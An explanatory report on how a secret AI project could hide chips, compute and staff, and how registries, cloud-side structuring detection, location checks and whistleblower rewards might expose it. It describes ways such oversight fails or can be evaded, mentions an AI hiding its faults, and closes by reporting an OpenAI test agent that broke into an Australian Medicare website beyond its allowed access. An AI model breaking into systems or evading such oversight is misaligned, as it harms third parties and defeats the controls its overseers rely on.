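In another case, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia itself counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said his company had "counted every one" of the chips deployed there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

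A large order can attract attention by itself. When one broker arranged a $120 million sale of servers with 2,400 H100s, Nvidia's rules required Nvidia staff to inspect the installation. Reporters found many of the smaller dealers because they advertise. A buyer who places one modest order and resells nothing leaves investigators much less evidence.

But that buyer depends on the seller's secrecy as well as its own. Epoch AI observes that catching a repeat offender exposes earlier transactions, so it expects investigators to detect many more deals than they prevent. A covert group could be exposed this way years after it bought the chips, though it might have finished its work by then.

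Investigators also have limited time to read the records they have. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year for export enforcement.

### What a small group could buy

The smuggling figures exaggerate what a private group could do on its own. Chinese buyers are hiding from American officials, who can't search a building in China, and they can buy from dealers who operate openly. A group hiding from its own government can expect neither advantage. If its own country restricted the chips, it would have to find a criminal seller, who could report it or sell to an undercover officer.

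But it would need very few chips by the standards of this trade. The 1,000 H100s in the earlier example are 0.15% of Epoch AI's median estimate. One Chinese seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described one order of 2,000. At the prices in Epoch AI's cases, 1,000 H100s would cost about $25 million from a manufacturer and perhaps twice that from a smuggler.

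In most rich countries the group could buy AI chips legally, as start-ups, universities and trading firms do. The purchase would leave a full set of records, but nothing in them would show that the group was hiding what it did with the chips.

Even a very good count of the world's chips would miss enough for such a group. Epoch AI says its median estimate is roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power, which implies a total of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A registry that accounted for 99.9% of that total would still miss 22,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 22 groups with 1,000 each.

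A group buying enough chips to train a frontier model could hardly avoid the attention of Nvidia, the server makers and their governments. It could match Grok 4's training run in 90 days with 160,000 H100s, which would cost around $4 billion. Those chips would have more computing power than those in the largest smuggling case in Epoch AI's database, and about a quarter as much as all the chips that may have been smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

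### Renting instead of buying

A group that rents chips doesn't need to buy them, find a building or sign an electricity contract, but the cloud company learns who the customer is, what hardware it wants and for how long. Providers typically hold the customer's name, billing address, card details and the internet addresses it logs in from. They also measure network traffic and energy use, mostly to keep their equipment working. To protect privacy, they don't normally look at the customer's code or data, so they may know a lot about a training run without knowing its purpose.

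Chinese companies could generally rent restricted chips in other countries without breaking American rules until a BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides a lot of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and applies to the total across linked sites.

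A data centre can't tell which customers have Chinese owners unless it asks. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how data centres check their customers' ownership. If a data centre withholds the information, the rule presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. The rule also covers customers that train models on behalf of a restricted company.

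None of this prevents an American or European group from renting 1,000 chips. The new checks would record the group's identity and owners, then clear it, because they screen for links to particular countries. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would go further in one respect. It would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access itself if the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

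### Detecting a job split among accounts

A customer might divide a large training run into pieces that each look too small to matter. Researchers call this compute structuring, after money launderers' practice of splitting bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way for cloud companies to detect it.

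The provider first sorts individual jobs by the total number of operations, the number per second, and the speed of the connections between servers. It classifies a job as training if it exceeds the limits on all three, and as possible training if it exceeds one or two. Seferis and Fist suggest screening for jobs above 10²⁴ operations if the law requires developers to report runs above 10²⁶, so that the provider can detect pieces of a larger run.

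The provider then adds up a customer's suspicious jobs, combining jobs that ran one after another and simultaneous jobs that exchanged a lot of data. If the total or the speed passes a second set of limits, someone inspects the customer. Adding false activity to disguise a job doesn't help, because the training still needs all its operations and the extra activity can only raise the measurements.

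Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit low enough that a frontier run below it would take at least three or four years, by which time the field would have advanced. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, the limit would be roughly 0.8 to 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, the peak speed of 800 to 1,060 H100s. A group renting 1,000 H100s would be right at the limit. In 90 days it could perform at most 8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the reporting threshold.

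The method was designed to find frontier runs, and its assumptions fit smaller projects badly. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies could host the work and that these companies would share information about large jobs, which they currently do only in part. Far more companies can rent out 1,000 chips. Seferis and Fist also accept many false alarms, because few developers can afford a frontier run and inspecting them would be cheap. If the limits were lowered to catch smaller projects, inspectors would have to visit many ordinary businesses. The method also examines one customer at a time, so it depends on identity checks that can tell when two accounts belong to the same people.

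Seferis and Fist identify one case where the method fails, which is when parts of a model can train separately and exchange almost no data. They thought this unlikely at frontier scale because the experiments they knew of used models with up to a billion parameters. Covenant-72B is more than 70 times as large. Its sites did exchange data, so it doesn't show the method failing, but their evidence about the limits of decentralised training is out of date. They also haven't tested the method on real cloud records, and they say that the public collections of such records don't represent frontier training.

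Fine-tuning an open-weight model may use too little computing power to reach any of these limits. Seferis and Fist acknowledge this problem for future models whose safeguards can be removed with little computing power.

### Chip registries and location checks

A chip registry would record who holds each advanced chip and where. Scher and Thiergart describe first locating a chip, by watching the factory or inspecting the chip's owner, and then keeping it under observation. Security cameras and repeated counts would be enough to keep track of it, but inspectors would need access to every site. CNAS has proposed a more modest version in which owners notify BIS when they export or transfer a restricted chip. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

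Location verification would let a chip report where it is without a visit. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compares several methods and considers signal delay the most promising. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a cryptographic signature that proves its identity. Because nothing travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

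maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply that takes 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km of the landmark. If the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip can't be in mainland China, which is about 2,000 km away at its nearest point. Using several landmarks narrows the area further. An owner can make a chip seem more distant by delaying its reply, but can't make the reply travel faster than light. The method also depends on protecting the secret key that signs the replies, because someone who extracted it from the chip could use another device to answer from an approved location.

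Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 landmarks could locate chips with good accuracy worldwide, and Nvidia could add the function by updating the chips' built-in software. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that puts accuracy at about 20 miles at best. A circle with that radius is about twice the size of Greater London, so the method can identify the country a chip is in but not the warehouse.

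Chips already sold are the main gap. A software update can reach them only if their owners install it, and smugglers have no reason to. Scher and Thiergart therefore want governments to locate existing chips through inspections, owners' reports and resale records before the chips become harder to trace. IAPS notes that regulators might one day be able to slow down or lock a chip remotely, which would give owners a reason to cooperate. But the millions of chips already in use have no such mechanism, and 1,000 H100s can do as much training in 2030 as they could in 2023.

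Nvidia is introducing a limited form of tracking. On 30 November 2026 it said that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It gave no start date. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, a very small part of the world's stock. Customers install it on their own servers, and it can cryptographically confirm the identity of chips from the two newest generations but not from the H100's generation (TecnoAndroid, 2026, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*). Earlier in November, Tom's Hardware had reported that Nvidia did not automatically receive the location of every customer's chips.

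A registry, like a map of computing sites, can't show what the chips are doing, so a registered owner could train a secret model and still pass every location check. It would still help investigators who already suspected the owner, because they would know how much computing power to account for and which building to inspect.

### The two American bills

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could track its chips but never put that in writing. Newsroom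 America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) gives his account, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

According to Eastland, congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defence act. The bill was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century.

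The version of the bill that the committee approved gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose one of several mechanisms, and it could choose periodic audits instead of signal-delay checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an owner who knows when an audit is coming can move the evidence first. The objection is sound, and it is why arms control treaties provide for challenge inspections. The committee's text also applies only to chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one, so it wouldn't cover a group that bought its chips in the United States and kept them there.

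According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would give people who provide original information about illegal exports 10% to 30% of the fines the government collects as a result. It would also bar their employers from dismissing or harassing them for reporting, and give BIS 60 days to open an investigation into any credible report. The Senate passed the bill in 2026 and sent it to the House, but it isn't among the three chip bills that Eastland lists as cleared for the defence act.

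CNAS thought that several of the smuggling cases reported in 2024 could each have led to penalties of over $200 million, which would bring an informant a reward of $20 million to $60 million. But the rewards come only from export fines, so an employee of a group that had bought or rented its chips legally at home could not claim one under this law for revealing what the group was training.

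## How long can the people involved keep a secret?

A group that gets its chips without attracting attention still has to trust everyone who works on the project. Any of them could expose it, deliberately or by accident. A small group is less likely to be exposed this way than a large one, if a few people can do the work and the group can recruit them without telling too many others.

### Would anyone notice missing specialists?

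Author lists on technical papers give a rough idea of how many people it takes to train a leading model. Eight people wrote the 2017 paper on the Transformer, and 31 wrote OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3. In 2024, DeepSeek listed about 200 people for its V3 model and Meta listed more than 500 for Llama 3. Some of the people listed contributed only a little. A group repeating published work could manage with fewer, and a handful of people can adapt an open-weight model.

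Few people have run large training jobs, and in 2025 Meta offered some of them pay packages reportedly worth more than $100 million. A covert group would struggle to compete with that, and it can't advertise. Recruiting also spreads the secret. If one candidate in four accepts, the group must approach 80 people to hire 20, and the other 60 will have heard something about the project and have no obligation to the group.

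Specialists have given away a secret project before by ceasing to publish. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, then serving in the armed forces, noticed that recent foreign journals no longer carried articles on nuclear physics. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge him to resume Soviet research, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

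Flyorov was right, but his letter may have mattered less than the popular story suggests. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. Högselius and Klüppelberg point out in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence had already reported the British and American work soon after Germany invaded in June 1941.

The same method would work poorly for detecting a small AI group. Flyorov noticed the silence because a whole field had stopped publishing at about the same time. AI is a far larger field, and its main conference accepted more than 5,000 papers in 2025. If 20,000 people publish AI research one year and 5% of them stop the next for ordinary reasons, a covert team of 20 that also stops would be hard to distinguish from the 1,000 others.

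AI researchers also have respectable reasons to stop talking about their work. The leading companies publish much less than they used to, and start-ups often disclose nothing. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised $1 billion when it had about ten employees. It has disclosed almost nothing about its research, so outsiders know the company exists but can't tell how much progress it has made. If a researcher joined a company like that, former colleagues would probably not ask many more questions.

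### A formula for keeping secrets

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated how long groups of different sizes can keep a secret. He mainly wanted to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, but the formula applies to other secrets too. If *N* people know the secret and each has a chance *p* of giving it away in a year, the chance of exposure within *t* years is

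1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ))

The part in the inner brackets, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, is the chance that at least one person reveals the secret in a given year. The rest of the formula converts this into the chance of a leak over several years. Grimes assumes that a single leak would end the conspiracy.

Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals. These were the mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) that Edward Snowden revealed, the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated, and bad forensic science at the FBI. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each scandal broke, and calculated *p* from that. The NSA had 30,000 employees and kept its secret for about six years, which gives a *p* of about 4 in a million. The FBI laboratory also kept its secret for six years but had only 500 people, so its *p*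 is 60 times higher. Grimes used the lower figure to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt.

| People who know | Chance of exposure in five years, *p* = 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ | Chance of exposure in five years, *p* = 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 99% |

*Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixes an error in how the original paper treated groups whose size changes. In the original, the chance that a secret had already come out could fall as conspirators died, which makes no sense. The correction adds up the risk over time. The formula above still holds for a group of constant size.

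The formula also gives odd results for very large groups. However many people know, the yearly figure in the inner brackets can't exceed 1, so the chance of exposure can't exceed 63% in the first year and takes at least three years to reach 95%. This is why Grimes estimates that a moon-landing hoax with 411,000 participants could last as long as 3.7 years. For groups of a few hundred or fewer, this limit makes almost no difference.

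### What the formula leaves out

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that the three cases can't support Grimes's conclusions. The cases are very different, and all of them came to light, so the sample includes no successfully kept secret. The Tuskegee researchers had even published their results in medical journals. Hagen also draws on the philosopher M Dentith, who noted that the people who exposed the three scandals worked in the same institutions and found out what was going on, but weren't conspirators themselves.

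The headcounts are another weakness. Grimes counted everyone at the NSA because he couldn't know how many had heard of the surveillance programme. If only 300 had, *p* would be 100 times higher, and the five-year risk for a group of 100 would be 18% instead of 0.2%. Counting too many people makes secrets look easier to keep than they are. The sample also leaves out secrets that were kept, which has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

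The model also treats people as independent, but one person's doubts can spread to others, and a quarrel can turn several members against the leader at once. Loyalty spreads too, but even a group of believers may have a member who talks. One of the Aum Shinrikyo members who murdered the lawyer and his family left the cult in February 1990 and anonymously sent the police a map showing where the killers had buried the child. The police searched and found nothing, and the case stayed unsolved until 1995, so a single leak doesn't always end a secret, although Grimes assumes it does. Conscience, fear and money all affect *p*, but the formula has no separate terms for them.

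Grimes deliberately left out discovery by outsiders. *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* recounts how burglars took files from an FBI office in 1971 and gave them to the press, exposing COINTELPRO, the bureau's secret campaign against American political groups. Police, neighbours and intelligence services also add to the risk of discovery.

For a group of 100, the table's two values of *p* give a yearly risk of between 0.04% and 2.4%, well below the 20% used in earlier examples. So outsiders are more likely than members to expose such a group, unless its members are much less reliable than Grimes's government employees. But an outsider who is already suspicious will usually look for an insider to question, as the agencies did with the Khan network.

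Even a confession may not convince anyone. Hagen gives several examples of people who claimed to know about famous assassinations without persuading the authorities. An informant's claims about an AI project are easier to check, because investigators can visit the address and look for the chips.

### The Manhattan Project

At its peak the Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. Workers came and went, so roughly 485,000 had taken part by August 1945. With 129,000 people over three years, Grimes's lower *p* gives a 71% chance of exposure. But most of the workers didn't know what they were making. *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021) cites historian Alex Wellerstein's guess that perhaps 1% knew the goal was an atomic weapon. Counting only 1% of the peak workforce cuts the chance to 1.6%.

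Neither figure describes what happened, because information leaked constantly, yet the secret was kept from the people it mattered most to deceive. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) reports that the project's official history counted more than 1,500 cases in which information reached people who weren't supposed to have it. Most seem to have been careless talk. If the cases fell within about two years, there was roughly one a year for every 170 people, which is more than 1,000 times Grimes's lower *p*. Small leaks are evidently common, and very few of them expose a project.

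Some leaks reached the newspapers. In March 1944 John Raper of the *Cleveland Press* wrote about a secret town of scientists in New Mexico under J. Robert Oppenheimer. He reported rumours that the scientists were working on poison gas or a very powerful explosive. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, tried to have him drafted and sent to the Pacific, but found that Raper was in his sixties. In an interview published by WQXR, a New York radio station, Wellerstein says that a major newspaper broke the rules on atomic secrecy every couple of weeks. He thinks Germany and Japan missed the stories partly because their intelligence in America was poor and partly because the truth was hard to pick out from the other rumours.

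The Soviet Union had much better sources. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave it a great deal of information about the bomb's design, and Stalin probably already knew about the weapon when President Truman mentioned it to him in July 1945. Truman had learned of the project only when he became president that April. Officials writing the project's internal history in 1944 mistakenly believed that they had stopped any substantial espionage (Aftergood 2014). Klehr and Haynes report in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* that the FBI and Army intelligence identified the chemist Clarence Hiskey as a Soviet source but never arrested him.

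A small group could copy few of the Manhattan Project's precautions. Groves wanted each scientist to know only what their job required, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that progress at Los Alamos depended on scientists talking freely across specialities. In a team of 20, nearly everyone would see most of the work anyway. Los Alamos also kept its staff and their families behind fences and controlled their outside communication. AI engineers who dislike such conditions can easily find another job. The official history credited the secrecy more to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers than to the threat of punishment, and a private group would need another cause its members cared about as much.

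### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union set up Biopreparat in the early 1970s, shortly after signing the treaty that banned biological weapons. It appeared to be a civilian organisation making vaccines and medicines, and it did make some, but it also developed plague, anthrax and other diseases as weapons. At its height it employed about 30,000 people.

Western governments had reasons to be suspicious. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence doubted this explanation, but some respected scientists outside government found it plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who later led the investigation that proved the anthrax had come through the air.

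The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain during a business trip to Paris in October 1989. He told British intelligence how large the programme was and what it had been making. Britain and the United States raised this privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, and their inspectors visited several sites in January 1991. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account and added to it.

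Western governments therefore did not learn the full scale of the programme for about 16 years. Grimes's lower *p* gives an 84% chance that a secret shared by 30,000 people would come out in that time, though fewer may have known this one, since many junior staff probably believed they were doing defensive or medical research. The Soviet state could also stop most people from leaving the country, and anyone who talked risked prison or worse. An employee of a private group in a free country could go to the police.

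### A secret that held for 27 years

GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, kept a more valuable discovery secret for much longer with far fewer people. In 1970 James Ellis, one of its mathematicians, showed that two people could in principle exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method, and a year later Malcolm Williamson found another. Their discovery, public-key cryptography, now protects most online payments.

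The agency told its American counterpart but didn't announce the discovery until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. Whitfield Diffie, an American cryptographer, had heard rumours and visited Ellis in 1982. Ellis hinted that GCHQ had made the discovery first, but wouldn't discuss it in detail. If 100 people knew, Grimes's lower *p* gives only about a 1% chance of exposure over 27 years, so the model is consistent with the secret lasting that long, although it can't explain why it did.

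The work needed no factory or unusual purchases, and it left no trace for outsiders to find. An AI method that ran on a few ordinary chips, as Byrnes expects, would be similarly easy to hide. But GCHQ's silence did not preserve its lead, because other people were working on the same problem. Diffie and Martin Hellman published the basic idea in 1976, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published their version of Cocks's method soon afterwards.

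### Leaks from AI companies

AI companies have more reason than most to keep secrets, and they often fail. In 2025 an xAI employee accidentally published online a key to dozens of the company's private models, and the key kept working for about two months. That August, Reuters published details of an internal Meta document on what the company's chatbots were allowed to say to children. In March 2026 Anthropic left a draft announcement of its unreleased model Claude Mythos where outsiders could read it. A few days later it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant.

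Three of these four leaks were accidents, which better motives or stricter contracts would not have prevented. A small group with no public products is less likely to have this kind of leak. Reporters follow the big companies closely and know many of their employees, but they don't call the staff of a company they have never heard of.

Deliberate theft can go unnoticed for longer. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential documents about its AI computing systems in May 2022, and Google did not discover the bulk of the copying until around the end of 2023. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Anyone with unrestricted access to a model's parameters could also copy them easily, according to AI Frontiers. A disillusioned member of a covert group could therefore take both proof of the project and a working copy of the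 model.

Large numbers of employees can sometimes keep quiet, too. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. Executives told the staff in April, but the public did not learn of it until The New York Times reported it in July 2024. Several hundred people had known for 15 months. The secret was embarrassing but not obviously dangerous, so few of them would have felt they had to report it.

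### Paying and protecting people who talk

Governments can make insiders more likely to speak up by paying them or protecting their jobs. In Grimes's model, making each person ten times as likely to talk has the same effect as having ten times as many people. At the higher *p*, that would raise the five-year risk for a group of 100 from 11% to 66%.

Some evidence suggests that rewards encourage insiders to report wrongdoing. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care and 14% in other industries. In health care, someone who reports fraud against the government can often claim a share of the recovered money. The gap is large, though health care may differ from other industries in other ways too.

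The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs the best-known reward programme. It pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects when original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. By September 2024 it had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. In the preceding year it received nearly 25,000 tips, over half of them from two people, and made 47 awards. An agency looking for covert AI projects would need enough staff to sort through tips like these and would need to work much faster, since SEC cases often take years.

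The SEC's whistleblower programme rewards people who report violations of securities law. It might cover an AI company that lied to its investors about a secret model, but it is unlikely to cover a privately funded group with no outside investors. No comparable reward exists for reporting an AI project merely because it is dangerous.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some AI employees who report dangers but doesn't pay them for doing so. A company may not punish staff responsible for managing serious safety risks if they tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The largest developers must also let staff report concerns anonymously inside the company. These rules apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The 1,000-chip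 group's 90-day run would use about a thirtieth of that. Its employees would therefore have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and secretly training a model that small may not be illegal.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025, but Congress had not passed it by the end of that year. As introduced, it has no compute threshold. It would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. An employee dismissed for reporting could get the job back with double the lost pay. The bill would also stop employers from using contracts to take these rights away. Contracts can deter people from speaking out, as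 when OpenAI, until May 2024, required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned.

These protections were designed for people with lawful jobs at ordinary companies. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes highly against private groups, but assumes that governments would write rules to suit such cases. A member of a covert group may have helped to break the law and may be afraid of the other members. Immunity from prosecution and physical protection would probably matter more to that person than getting their job back, which would be no use if their employer went to prison. Prosecutors already offer immunity and protection to gang members who give evidence.

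## Could a company's leaders develop advanced AI behind closed doors?

The leaders of a large AI company wouldn't need to hide their chips, electricity or staff, only how capable their best model had become. An informant can expose a hidden site by leading the police to it, but finding chips in this company's building wouldn't expose the secret, because a large AI company is expected to have them there.

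Power use wouldn't reveal the model either. Suppose the leaders reserved 1% of a site like xAI's Colossus, or 2,000 of its 200,000 chips. If those chips performed like H100s, they could run about 54,000 copies of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI's power estimates are far too rough to detect a 1% change. Power use might not change at all, since a chip uses about as much electricity doing research as it does serving customers.

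Internal deployment, the use of a model within the company that developed it, is lawful and routine. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how internal models can differ from the public versions. Staff often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and a company may let a model read its private code or start training runs. Outsiders learn about a public model from its users, journalists, rivals and the researchers who test it, but they usually learn about an internal one only if the company tells them or somebody leaks the information.

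### Kokotajlo's argument

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader and a former OpenAI researcher, guesses that the public typically hears of a leading AI capability three to nine months after it first exists. He defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects the delay to grow once a company has AGI, because its leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down by the government. They would also use the AGI to speed up their research, so a six-month delay would hide far more progress than it does now.

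Kokotajlo thinks the leaders would tell the White House, even if they were acting against everyone else's interests. If they hid the project from the President and an employee exposed them, he might shut it down. If they had already told him that the technology was dangerous and asked for help keeping it from China, he would probably see the employee as a traitor. Kokotajlo also expects the Chinese government to find out by spying, much as Stalin knew more than Congress about the Manhattan Project.

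At least one state would know about a project like this, while Congress, the public, outside scientists and most of the company's own staff would not. But leaders who distrusted their country's president might hide the model from him too, for fear that he would take over the company.

Kokotajlo fears that a few dozen people would have to judge in a hurry whether the AI was trustworthy, with every incentive to believe that it was. One mistake could be catastrophic if the AI tried to hide its faults. He also fears that, even if the AI were trustworthy, a tiny group would control something that could help them take over the government.

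Testing a model just before its release comes too late to prevent either outcome. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares such testing to crash tests for cars. Crash tests work because the main danger is to the customer, but a powerful AI model could do harm before it has any customers.

The estimate of three to nine months comes without data. Anthropic's accidental leak about Claude Mythos confirmed that a company can have an important model the public hasn't heard of, but one case can't establish the usual delay. Kokotajlo's account of the leaders' motives is more convincing, because each motive would apply even to people with good intentions.

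### Customers, investors, rivals and spies

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers why such secrecy might fail. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do AI research and capabilities grow extremely fast. The essay calls a secret one somewhat unlikely but plausible.

The need for money is one obstacle to secrecy, because AI companies keep having to raise capital and impressive public products help them do it. One middle estimate for the cost of an intelligence explosion is $10 billion to $100 billion, but the full range is $70 million to $2 trillion, which is too wide to support firm conclusions. Private investors have financed projects costing tens of billions of dollars before, including the Channel Tunnel ($21 billion in today's money) and a $54 billion gas project in Australia, but they knew what they were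 paying for. A company hiding its best model would have to persuade investors with weaker models, or show the best one to a few investors and trust them to keep quiet.

An established company could develop advanced AI in secret more easily than a start-up because it could keep selling its older models. It would still lose customers if a rival sold something better. A commenter on the essay argued that competition also lowers the value of a small lead, since cheap models can do many of the same tasks as expensive ones. Competition therefore limits how long it is worth keeping a capability hidden. If the leader is six months ahead, a rival may announce the same capability after six months.

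Kokotajlo once thought that announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He has since concluded that they will race about as hard as they can anyway, so secrecy helps the leader less than he had thought. Company leaders may disagree with him, and whether they stayed silent would depend on their own view of the race.

Foreign spies might discover the model without exposing it at home. Their government would have good reasons to say nothing, as the Soviet Union did about the Manhattan Project during the Second World War. The essay acknowledges that a government has less reason to run a project covertly if foreign rivals are likely to discover it, but that doesn't help the public if a company's leaders are mainly hiding the model from their own regulators.

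Secrecy could be impossible if AGI had to learn from millions of conversations with customers. Kokotajlo admits that his prediction would then be wrong, but he expects companies to develop AGI without such conversations.

Employees might also talk, but a true warning about a powerful model would sound much like ordinary AI hype. The essay's author thinks an employee who posted that the company's AI was massively speeding up research would probably convince few people. Commenters suggested that a whistleblower would need logs of the model at work, its research results or a lot of internal correspondence. Outsiders might also calculate that the company had far more computing power than its public products needed, but they would have to know how much each model uses and how many people use it.

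### When AI does the research

A company could reduce the number of people who know about a secret project by giving their work to AI. In one essay's scenario, a very small team of scientists directs thousands of AI workers. AI workers can't resign or meet a journalist, and the company can record everything they write and erase what they remember. It could also use AI to monitor the remaining human staff.

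Grimes's formula gives a rough idea of how team size affects the risk of exposure. If the company needs to keep the model secret for nine months, and people talk as often as in his higher estimate, the chance of exposure is 8% with 500 people and about 0.5% with 30. AI staff may be much less discreet than the government employees he studied. If they were ten times as likely to talk, the figures would be 41% and 5%. The formula leaves out accidental leaks from the company's computers.

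How close are companies to needing so few people? Kwon and Casper cite Dario Amodei's statement that AI generated about 90% of Anthropic's internal code. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that AI wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its products and systems that May. The share did not necessarily fall, because there are different ways to count AI-written code. Neither figure measures how many researchers the company could do without.

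Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. But Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met its goal of building an "automated AI research intern" by that month. By OpenAI's definition, the intern does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI's next target is a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

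On these figures, AI research still takes a lot of people. Companies' current use of AI may even spread knowledge of new models, because they gain the most by giving a model to many engineers, who then find out how good it is. Leaders who restricted a new model to 30 people would lose much of that benefit until the model could do most of the research with little help.

AI workers can also attract attention in ways that human staff would not. Some of OpenAI's internal agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) have broken into other organisations' computers, and break-ins like these could expose a secret project.

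### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent a question about medical spending in Australia. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and read internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

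The break-in happened on 18 June, American time, and OpenAI discovered it 54 days later, on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. After another 30 days, on 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the government agency responsible for the website. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it about a day and a half later. The Prime Minister's office didn't hear of the breach for nine days. The public learned of it on 24 September, 98 days after the break-in.

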